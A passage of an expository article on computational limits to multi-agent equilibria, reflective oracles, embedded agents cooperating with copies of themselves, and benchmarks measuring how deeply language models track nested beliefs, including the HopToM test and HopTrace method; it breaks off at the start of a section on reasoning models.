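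Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, showed that finding an equilibrium can be hard with only three players. One obstacle is working out the punishment. Suppose Ann and Ben want to punish Carol in a game based on the dinner host's problem of seating 20 guests at three tables with no enemies together. Ann and Ben each name a guest and a table. Carol wins 1 if they put the same guest at different tables or two enemies at the same table, or if she picks one of them and correctly guesses which guest that player named. If a valid seating plan exists, Ann and Ben can each pick a guest at random and name that guest's table in the plan, which holds Carol to an average of 1/20. If no valid plan exists, she can always average at least 1/20 + 1/1,200. Finding out how severely they can punish her is therefore NP-hard.

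Players could still look for an equilibrium that does not need the harshest punishment, but Borgs and colleagues prove that no general shortcut exists. They add a player called the kibitzer to any game. Each round, the kibitzer names one of the other players and an action that player could have taken instead. If the alternative would have earned more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. All other payoffs are 0. For example, if Ann and Ben both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, Ann would earn 3 in the original game, but she would have earned 4 by defecting. The kibitzer can therefore name Ann and defection, and collect 1 from her.

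Every player can guarantee at least 0 and the payoffs always add up to 0, so everyone gets exactly 0 in any equilibrium of the repeated game. The kibitzer can make a profit unless Ann and Ben are at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they must play one in every round. A fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games, a PPAD-complete problem. The result also covers approximate equilibria, and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still describes two-player games as easy and three-player games as hard.

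The kibitzer's game is an odd test of cooperation, though, because the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unconvincing, so they modify the game to let players do each other a small amount of harm. Their proof still works, but only if the harm is small compared with the error the players tolerate, so it does not show that equilibria are hard to find in games where cooperation is worth a lot.

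### How cryptography makes the punishment work

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but reject its conclusion. Borgs and colleagues require an equilibrium to withstand every possible deviation, even those that would take an infeasible amount of computation. Halpern and colleagues argue that if complexity matters because real players have limited computing power, then the player who deviates should be limited too. They assume that all players run in polynomial time and can remember the results of earlier computations. Under these assumptions, if secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time method finds an approximate equilibrium of any repeated game with a fixed number of players who are patient enough.

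It works like this for Ann, Ben and Carol:

1. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. The players turn it into a fixed schedule of moves that gives each of them almost the same average payoff.
2. Everyone follows the schedule for as long as the others do.
3. If Carol departs from it, Ann and Ben each generate a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which decrypts it. They have no private channel, so they announce the public keys through their moves in the game. Some actions stand for 0 and the rest for 1.
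4. One of them picks a random number, called a seed, encrypts it with the other's public key and sends it in the same way. Carol sees every move but cannot work out the seed.
5. Ann and Ben feed the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. The output tells them which combination of moves to punish her with in each round.

The shared seed lets Ann and Ben coordinate their punishment without letting Carol predict it. A linear program can find the harshest coordinated punishment, and the problem is NP-hard only when they have to randomise independently. The seed also means that Ann and Ben no longer need a Nash equilibrium to leave the kibitzer with no profitable suggestion. A correlated equilibrium does this too, and they can compute one quickly.

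The main practical drawback is the time Ann and Ben need to exchange keys. Carol can profit freely until they finish, so the players have to care a great deal about the distant future. Suppose the exchange takes 10,000 rounds, Carol can earn up to 4 more per round than she would under punishment, and the players tolerate a gain of 0.1 from deviating. The proof then requires that each round count at most about one part in 1.2 million less than the one before. Software agents that interact many times a second might be that patient, and agents with a private channel could send the seed directly. But if Carol has enough computing power to break the encryption, she can predict the punishment and avoid much of it.

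Ann and Ben may also be tempted not to punish Carol, since punishing her can hurt them too. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version in which punishment lasts for a limited time before everyone returns to the schedule. The punishment is short enough that the punishers do better by carrying it out, and they use new keys each time so that nobody gains much from knowing an old one.

### When limited memory helps cooperation

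Repetition does not lead to cooperation between computationally unlimited players who know exactly when the game will end. In the last of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, both should defect because there are no later rounds to affect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they should defect then too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that cooperation can be rational when players can use only strategies of limited complexity.

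The players in such models are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's reply determines the next state. Suppose Ben's automaton cooperates until Ann defects and then defects forever, which takes only two states. Ann could gain 1 by defecting in round 100 alone, but her automaton would need 100 different states to do so. While Ben cooperates, its input never changes, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. With only 99 states, it would have to defect by round 99, gaining 1 and then losing at least 2 in the final round. So if both automata have at most 99 states, cooperating throughout is an equilibrium.

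Some cooperation is still possible when the players' automata can count to 100. In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994), Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that players can cooperate in equilibrium unless the number of states in their automata is exponential in the number of rounds. An automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, or about 10³⁰, has a separate state for every sequence of moves Ben might have made before each of the 100 rounds. It can carry out any strategy, so the limit on states has no effect and the argument for defecting from round 1 applies again.

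However, even a small program can have a huge number of states. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and at one bit per round, a game of a million rounds corresponds to about 125 kilobytes. Memory limits alone are therefore unlikely to make current AI systems cooperate.

### Games with no equilibrium at all

Limits on computation can also remove every equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a game in which two players get the same list of increasingly difficult puzzles, and whoever solves more wins. The puzzles use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the *n*th version of the game, trying every answer to puzzle number *i* takes about $n^i$ attempts. Any polynomial limit on running time leaves some puzzles too hard to solve, but a player with a larger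 polynomial limit can solve more of them. Since there is no largest polynomial, a player can always do better by using more time, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern, Pass and Reichman compare this to Bitcoin miners, who keep buying more powerful hardware to solve puzzles before their rivals.

A game can also lack an equilibrium when both players have a fixed number of computing steps. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and then whoever has more steps left gets a bonus. In ordinary matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. But if Ben chooses at random, Ann wins half the time whatever she does, so she does better by always choosing heads and saving the steps needed to generate a random bit. Ben can then exploit her. Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium here because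 it assumes that randomising uses no computing steps.

In both examples the game rewards players directly for computing more or for saving computation. An equilibrium can still exist when players use computation only to implement an ordinary game. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) considers a game in which Ann seals a choice in an envelope, Ben guesses it, and Ann then opens or destroys the envelope. Two programs can play this game with a cryptographic commitment scheme, in which Ann sends an encrypted choice that Ben cannot read and that she cannot later change. The paper proves that if a computational game faithfully represents a finite game in this way, every Nash equilibrium of the finite game has a counterpart that polynomial-time players can carry out. The proof ignores negligible gains, because otherwise Ben could always do slightly better by making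 a few more guesses at the key.

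## Whether equally capable agents can predict each other at all

Most of the obstacles so far are limits on computing time. With a faster computer, Ann can solve a larger I-POMDP or find an equilibrium of a larger game. But some predictions are impossible however fast the computer is, and the game of matching pennies shows why.

Suppose Ann wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each uses a deterministic program, one that always makes the same move in the same situation. Ann's program predicts Ben's move and copies it, while Ben's predicts Ann's move and plays the opposite. If both predictions were correct, Ann's coin would have to both match Ben's and differ from it. So at least one program must predict wrongly or never finish. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

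The argument depends on the players being roughly equal. If Ben's program always stops within a million steps and Ann has time for a billion, she can run his program, see his move and win every round. Equal players can still predict the probabilities of each other's moves. At the game's equilibrium, for example, each correctly predicts that the other will choose at random.

### Learning to predict by playing

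In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players learn such probabilities from experience. The players repeat the same game forever, see every past move and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always follows the plan with the highest expected payoff. The prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate and that their play comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

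Even a very small grain of truth is enough for one agent to learn to predict another. Suppose Ben's strategy is deterministic and Ann gives it a prior probability of one in a million. She must then give at least that probability to the whole sequence of moves he will make. Each time she gives a probability of one half or less to the move he actually makes next, the probability she has given to the sequence so far falls by at least half. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long they play.

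It is hard to find a prior that contains a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case that works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of these strategies never defects first. Whatever probabilities Ann gives to Ben's possible strategies, her best response is also on the list, so Ben's prior includes it. The players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round onwards.

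This no longer holds if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 if only one defects) and each round counts for 90 per cent of the one before. Suppose also that Ann comes to think there is a 70 per cent chance that Ben will defect from now on and a 30 per cent chance that he is playing tit-for-tat. If Ben will defect from now on, defecting this round earns her 1 more than cooperating. If he is playing tit-for-tat, she gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, when she cooperates and he copies her defection. That later loss is worth 2.7 now, so she loses 1.7 overall. Since 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 1.7, she should defect now and go back to cooperating if Ben turns out to have cooperated, which no strategy on the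 list does.

Ben could add Ann's new plan to his prior, but this might change his own best response, and Ann would then have to add that response to her prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that this process may never end. To avoid it, the players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The grain of truth problem is the problem of finding a large set of this kind.

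### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements for such a set conflict. His result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse if the opponent can see the move coming. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list the four requirements that no set of strategies can meet together:

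- Learnability: players who use strategies from the set learn to predict each other.
- Caution and symmetry: a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the set.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

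Another diagonal argument shows the conflict. Suppose Ann's strategy is a nearly best response to her beliefs, and the fixed probability is 10 per cent. By purity, the set contains a deterministic strategy that only uses moves Ann makes more than 10 per cent of the time. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that always does the opposite. If Ben plays this opposite strategy, Ann learns to predict him and should match his coin every time. But her strategy has more than a 10 per cent chance of showing the other side in every round, so it is not a nearly best response.

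Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result relies on uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff in matching pennies. If Ann is rational, she randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and the probability of an exact tie is now zero. She therefore picks one side for certain, and so does Ben. If each could predict the other's choice, whoever was going to lose would switch. So the players cannot all optimise exactly and also learn to predict each other. The argument does not cover players willing to randomise between options that are only nearly equal in value.

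### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle.

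The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle may assign the probability of that happening to either output.

Letting the oracle randomise avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so "yes" would be wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case. No other mixture works. If the oracle answered "yes" 60 per cent of the time, for example, the program would output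 1 only 40 per cent of the time, and the oracle should always have answered "no".

With such an oracle, Ann can predict Ben without running his program. She asks whether his program outputs 1, which stands for heads, with probability above 0.5. Depending on the answer, she then asks about 0.25 or 0.75, and she keeps halving the range in this way. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide. Ben can ask about her program at the same time without starting an endless loop. If Ann plays heads when Ben's probability of heads is above one half, and Ben plays heads when hers is below one half, the oracle's answers are consistent only if both probabilities are exactly one half, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

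Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a class that contains its own best responses:

1. They list every program that can consult the oracle. The oracle fills in any missing probabilities, so each program gives a complete description of how an opponent, or the world, might behave.
2. A player's prior is a weighted average of everything on the list. A program with access to the oracle can compute this average too, so the prior is itself on the list.
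3. From the prior, the player can estimate the expected payoff of each move as precisely as necessary. But if two moves are exactly equal, no finite estimate will reveal it, and a program that waited for a winner might never move. The player therefore writes another program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 + V_{\text{heads}} - V_{\text{tails}}\big)$$

where each *V* is the expected payoff of a move, on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either move is a best response.

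The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, and every other player's prior already gives it some weight. The class of such programs includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, so it is far larger than the list of prisoner's dilemma strategies.

Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to such players. Wyeth and colleagues (who include Leike and Taylor) were the first to construct the class of strategies the theorem requires and prove that it applies. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, although a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomise.

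This does not contradict Nachbar, because the class violates purity. The class contains a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about program number *t* on the list and makes the move that program is less likely to make. Every deterministic program on the list therefore makes a different move from this strategy in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument fails here because the class is countable and cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has freedom in how it completes programs that never finish, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that this gives it enough influence over expected payoffs to make exact ties possible.

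### When the game itself is unknown

A grain of truth may not be enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Ben could win every round by learning her pattern, but he starts out almost certain that if he ever changes his routine, he will get nothing from then on. He never tests this belief, so he never corrects it. Ann has a similar belief about her own routine.

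Thompson sampling makes the players explore. Ann picks one hypothesis at random, each with its current probability, follows the best plan for it for a while, and then picks again, rather than averaging over all hypotheses. If everyone does this, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. The players still may not learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

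### Why the solution is not a practical algorithm

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, without ever indicating when a guess is close. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever stop by running it and outputting "no" until it stops, then "yes". The guess is eventually correct, but while it is still "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

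Leike and colleagues approximate the oracle in stages, after numbering all possible questions. At stage *k*, their procedure assigns rough answers to the first *k* questions and runs the programs involved for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then refines the answers and adds another question. If it cannot continue consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to each stage only a finite number of times, so every answer eventually settles. At stage 10 alone, each of the ten questions has 1,025 possible answers, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations. An agent that must act immediately can use the latest answers, but it has no limit on how wrong they may be. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they hope it will lead to practical methods.

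### One oracle for all players

All the players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt at the start, each player should join the project if the other's probability of joining is above one half. One oracle can consistently report that both will join, and another that both will stay out. If Ann consults the first and Ben the second, she joins alone and gets 0.

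So the oracle both makes predictions and settles which of several consistent sets of expectations everyone will hold, a problem separate agents normally have to solve for themselves. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two copies of the same software could at least run the same approximation for the same number of steps and get the same guesses, even if the guesses were wrong. Agents from different developers would have no guarantee that their guesses matched.

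### Agents that predict themselves

Most Bayesian planners form beliefs about the world but treat their own choices as coming from outside it. Meulemans and colleagues instead study "embedded" agents, whose hypotheses, which they call universes, cover their own actions as well as the rest of the world. An embedded Ann updates her beliefs after her own moves as well as Ben's, because her actions are evidence about which universe she is in.

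If Ann's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, including Ben and his predictions of her, her predictions of both players converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as infinite-order theory of mind. Ann makes one set of predictions about a world in which Ben's predictions already influence what happens. The finitely nested agents of an I-POMDP instead build a model of the other agent, then a model of its model of them, and so on. Ann's predictions converge to a fixed point, a set of predictions that come true when both agents act on them. She reaches it only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't establish how much computation she needs.

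Reflective oracles provide a suitable prior for embedded agents too. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an alternative exists, called the "reflective universal inductor". Its oracle answers questions about the agents' own predictor, such as whether it gives the next bit of a history more than a 70 per cent chance of being 1. As a result, programs that run forever add no arbitrary probabilities to the predictions. But all agents must share a prior as well as an oracle, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

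### Cooperating with a copy

Ann can also learn something about Ben from her own actions if the two are alike. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Since the copies will make the same choice, an embedded agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

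The agents don't have to know in advance that they are copies. In another of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy. If the other is not a copy, each assumes that its strategy was drawn independently from a known distribution. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if not, so an agent cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other is a copy.

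Suppose α is 20 per cent. Both agents defect at first. Each time their moves match, the copy hypothesis becomes more likely, because two unrelated strategies would probably have differed at some point. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in all *k* rounds. With α at 20 per cent, this passes one half when $m_k$ falls below 0.25, and both agents cooperate from then on. If $m_k$ never falls that low, for instance because 30 per cent of the strategies in the distribution always defect against a defector, they defect forever.

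Cooperation therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. But in this example a single mismatched move rules out an exact copy, and two instances of the same language model could easily choose different moves if they sampled their answers at random or had different instructions. The general framework also allows for looser similarity, in which agents share only part of their reasoning, but one agent's choice may then be too weak as evidence about the other's to support cooperation.

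Another objection comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects. Ann's choice does not cause Ben's, and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he does, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium even between copies. On this view, Ann has no reason to cooperate just because doing so is a sign that Ben will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues instead follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself is treated as evidence of what the other agent will do. Its defenders can reply that exact copies never get the 3 and 0 outcomes, and that copies who reason this way earn 2 each while causal reasoners earn 1.

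Meulemans and colleagues say they made this choice because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it fits current AI prediction models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and do not easily separate causes from signs. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't answer the objection that Ann is giving up a payoff she could have had.

The convergence theorems do not settle the dispute, because they apply only to beliefs about what actually happens. Once both agents always cooperate, neither learns how the other would respond to defection. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent that is also unsure of the rules can reach the same cooperation by falsely believing that its own move causes the other's. They also prove that when agents must learn the rules, any set of deterministic strategies can be a subjective equilibrium of this kind,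 given suitable beliefs about untried actions. The causal objection has less force when agents choose programs that read each other's code, because Ann's choice of program can then actually change what Ben's program does.

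## How deeply language models track nested beliefs

Agents with reflective oracles exist only in theory, and most AI agents in use are language models. Researchers test how well these models track nested beliefs by giving them a short story and then a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question has order 4 because it names four layers of belief. Test designers have usually assumed that a model must track all four layers to answer it.

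*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption often fails. Suppose all four friends watch the cake go into the cupboard, and each can see the others watching. A model can then correctly answer "the cupboard" by remembering the last move and ignoring all four names.

### Effective order

To measure how much depth a question really needs, You and colleagues build it up one name at a time and look for the latest event that settles each version. The effective order is the number of different events they find:

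$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k\}| \le k$$

Here *k* is the number of names in the question, and $s_j$ is the event that settles the version with the first *j* names. Take this story:

1. Amy puts the cake in the fridge while Ben, Carol and Dan watch.
2. Dan leaves. Amy moves the cake to the oven while Ben and Carol watch.
3. Carol leaves. Amy moves the cake to the cupboard while Ben watches.
4. Ben leaves. Amy moves the cake to the table.

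| Where does... | Answer | Settled by event |
|---|---|---|
| Amy think the cake is? | Table | 4 |
| Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Cupboard | 3 |
| Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | Oven | 2 |
| Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Fridge | 1 |

The last question has an effective order of 4 because a different event settles each of its four versions. When everyone watches the last move together, a single event settles all four versions, and the effective order is 1.

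A high effective order does not rule out every shortcut. In this story, Dan thinks the cake is in the fridge, so a model that ignores everyone except Dan also gets the right answer. If Dan comes back alone and sees the cake on the table, his own belief changes, but Amy doesn't know this. The answer to the four-layer question is still "the fridge", so the shortcut fails. You et al. check for such coincidences separately.

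### What the older tests measured

You et al. applied this measure to the hardest questions in three widely used tests. They used the logs of the programs that generated the stories to work out who saw what.

| Test | Highest order | Questions at that order | Average effective order | Questions that need the full depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
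| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four separate events, and 89 need only one or two. In 85 per cent of the questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. The most common reason a layer of belief needs no event of its own is that the added character saw the same event as the characters before. In about a third of cases, the characters saw different parts of the story, but nothing happened to the object in between. In the rest, a single remark about what someone believes determines the answer for several layers.

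Hi-ToM's answer key is also unreliable. Each question appears in two formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies give different answers as correct.

These problems cast doubt on earlier reports of human-level performance. The best known, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), appeared in January 2026 but reports tests run between February 2023 and January 2024. The team wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements and collected more than 29,000 responses from people in the UK. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better on the deepest statements, which the team counted as sixth order. But their count includes the reader and every mental state mentioned, so You and colleagues put those statements at order 3 or 4, with an average effective order of only 2. GPT-4's result shows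 that it understood the stories well, but is only weak evidence that it can track deeply nested beliefs.

A small drop in accuracy on deeper questions is also weak evidence that a model can track nested beliefs. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models with downloadable weights two-choice questions at levels 1 to 7. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points per level for the models and 1.7 for people. But a model that guesses will also show little or no drop, because it will score about 50 per cent at every level. On simple false-belief stories, the same models averaged 77 per cent and people 98 per cent.

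Newer models do well at shallow depths. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested six models and a group of people on tasks that required planning actions to give someone a particular belief. The newest model, GPT-5, did better than people on the false-belief tasks, but these went no deeper than second order.

### A test that needs every layer

HopToM is the test that You and colleagues built themselves. They decided who would see what, and who would know about it, before writing any of the stories. Its 100 plots involve things like lies, secret observation and late news, and each is written both as prose and as dialogue. Every story has five questions, one at each order from 1 to 5, that can only be answered by tracking every layer of belief. It also has four control questions that name two to five layers but mostly need fewer, or that have the same answer as a simpler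 question. Models have to write their own answers instead of picking from a list.

You and colleagues ran the test on four commercial models in September 2026. With direct prompting, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, the percentages of correct answers on the full-depth questions were:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
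| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Two models improve slightly at order 5, possibly because of how the stories are built. As in the cake story, the deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

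Asking the models to reason step by step helped considerably. On the prose stories, average accuracy was 39.3 per cent at order 4 and 34.8 per cent at order 5. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49 per cent at order 4, Gemini 3 Flash 43, GPT-6 Sol 42 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 23. (The direct-prompting figures include the dialogues, so the comparison is approximate.)

The answer format can matter even more. When You et al. offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5's score on all the prose-story questions, including the controls, rose from 34.0 to 92.4 per cent. GPT-6 Sol improved only from 55.4 to 58.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2 to 30.0. A list of options lets a model eliminate wrong answers, but it's not clear why this would help one model so much and hurt another. Neither format alone reliably shows how deeply a model can reason.

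People also found the questions hard. In a pilot study, 20 adults read three of the stories and answered 58.3 per cent of the first-order questions correctly, but only 6.7 per cent at order 4 and 11.7 per cent at order 5. They scored 41.7 per cent on the fourth-order controls, which suggests that the shortcuts helped them. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text, so the study doesn't show that models are better than people at answering these questions.

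Effort also matters for people. In an earlier psychology experiment, adults got 80 per cent of level-5 questions right on an existing test but only 17 per cent on a revised version. In a follow-up, people who were offered large bonuses, encouraged to take their time and given help with a strategy got 45 per cent right on the revised version.

When models get a deep question wrong, they often answer a shallower one. You et al. examined two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At order 4, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a version of the question with fewer names. To find out which part of the story each answer depended on, the researchers hid one paragraph at a time from the model. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made the model's answer at least 100,000 times less likely on average. For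 the shallower answers, the models relied on the wrong evidence. Hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made almost no difference, and hiding the one that settled the shallower question usually had the largest effect.

### Reading the story once and answering by program

You and colleagues also developed a method called HopTrace, which divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and lists its events in order, recording where the object was, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. For the cake story, the list might be:

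1. Fridge: Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan, all aware of each other
2. Oven: Amy, Ben and Carol, all aware of each other
3. Cupboard: Amy and Ben, both aware of each other
4. Table: Amy

The program finds where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is by searching backwards through the list for the latest event that all three saw together, which is the second event. If Dan had secretly watched the others, the list would record that he knew about them but they did not know about him. The program searches the whole list separately for each version of the question, and the same list can be used to answer any number of questions.

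You and colleagues compared HopTrace with step-by-step prompting and with two methods that call the model many times. One of these, TimeToM, builds a timeline of each character's beliefs. The other, RecToM, comes from Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*. It works out Amy's view of the story, then Ben's view as Amy would see it, and so on until only a simple question about the object's location remains. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the same four models on the prose stories:

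| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HopTrace beats the best alternative by 22.0 points at order 4 and 38.5 points at order 5. It also needs far less computation, using one call and about 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per story to answer all nine questions. To answer only the five full-depth questions, TimeToM uses about 34 calls and 86,000 tokens, and RecToM uses about 32 calls and 165,000 tokens. HopTrace therefore uses 20 to 39 times fewer tokens, even if all its tokens are counted towards those five questions.

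Most of the remaining difficulty is in turning the story into an accurate list. HopTrace is more accurate at order 5 than at order 2, so its errors do not simply build up with depth. When You and colleagues supplied correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1 to 100 per cent. Leaving out information about who knew that someone else was watching lowered accuracy by 23.5 points on average. This fits the formal finding that private observations, more than nesting depth, make belief tracking computationally demanding.

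A program can search the list easily, but some language models struggle to. When the models did the search themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4 per cent.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the program follows the same rules that You and colleagues used to determine the correct answers. HopTrace's advantage is smaller on Hi-ToM, which other researchers designed, where it averages 84.9 per cent compared with 73.3 for step-by-step prompting. The lists also contain only definite beliefs about things chosen in advance, such as the location of a cake. They cannot represent doubt, partial trust or beliefs inferred from hints, all of which matter to an agent deciding whether to believe a partner.

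The comparison may also be unfair to RecToM. Lei and colleagues report that it scored 98.5 per cent on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, and 100 per cent with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The version tested by You and colleagues scored only 67.5 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the gap may come from the conflicting answer keys and from differences in the questions, since Lei and colleagues used a selection of 400. But You and colleagues also had to adapt RecToM's prompts, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

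### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The results of two papers from early 2026 seem to conflict on whether this helps with theory of mind.

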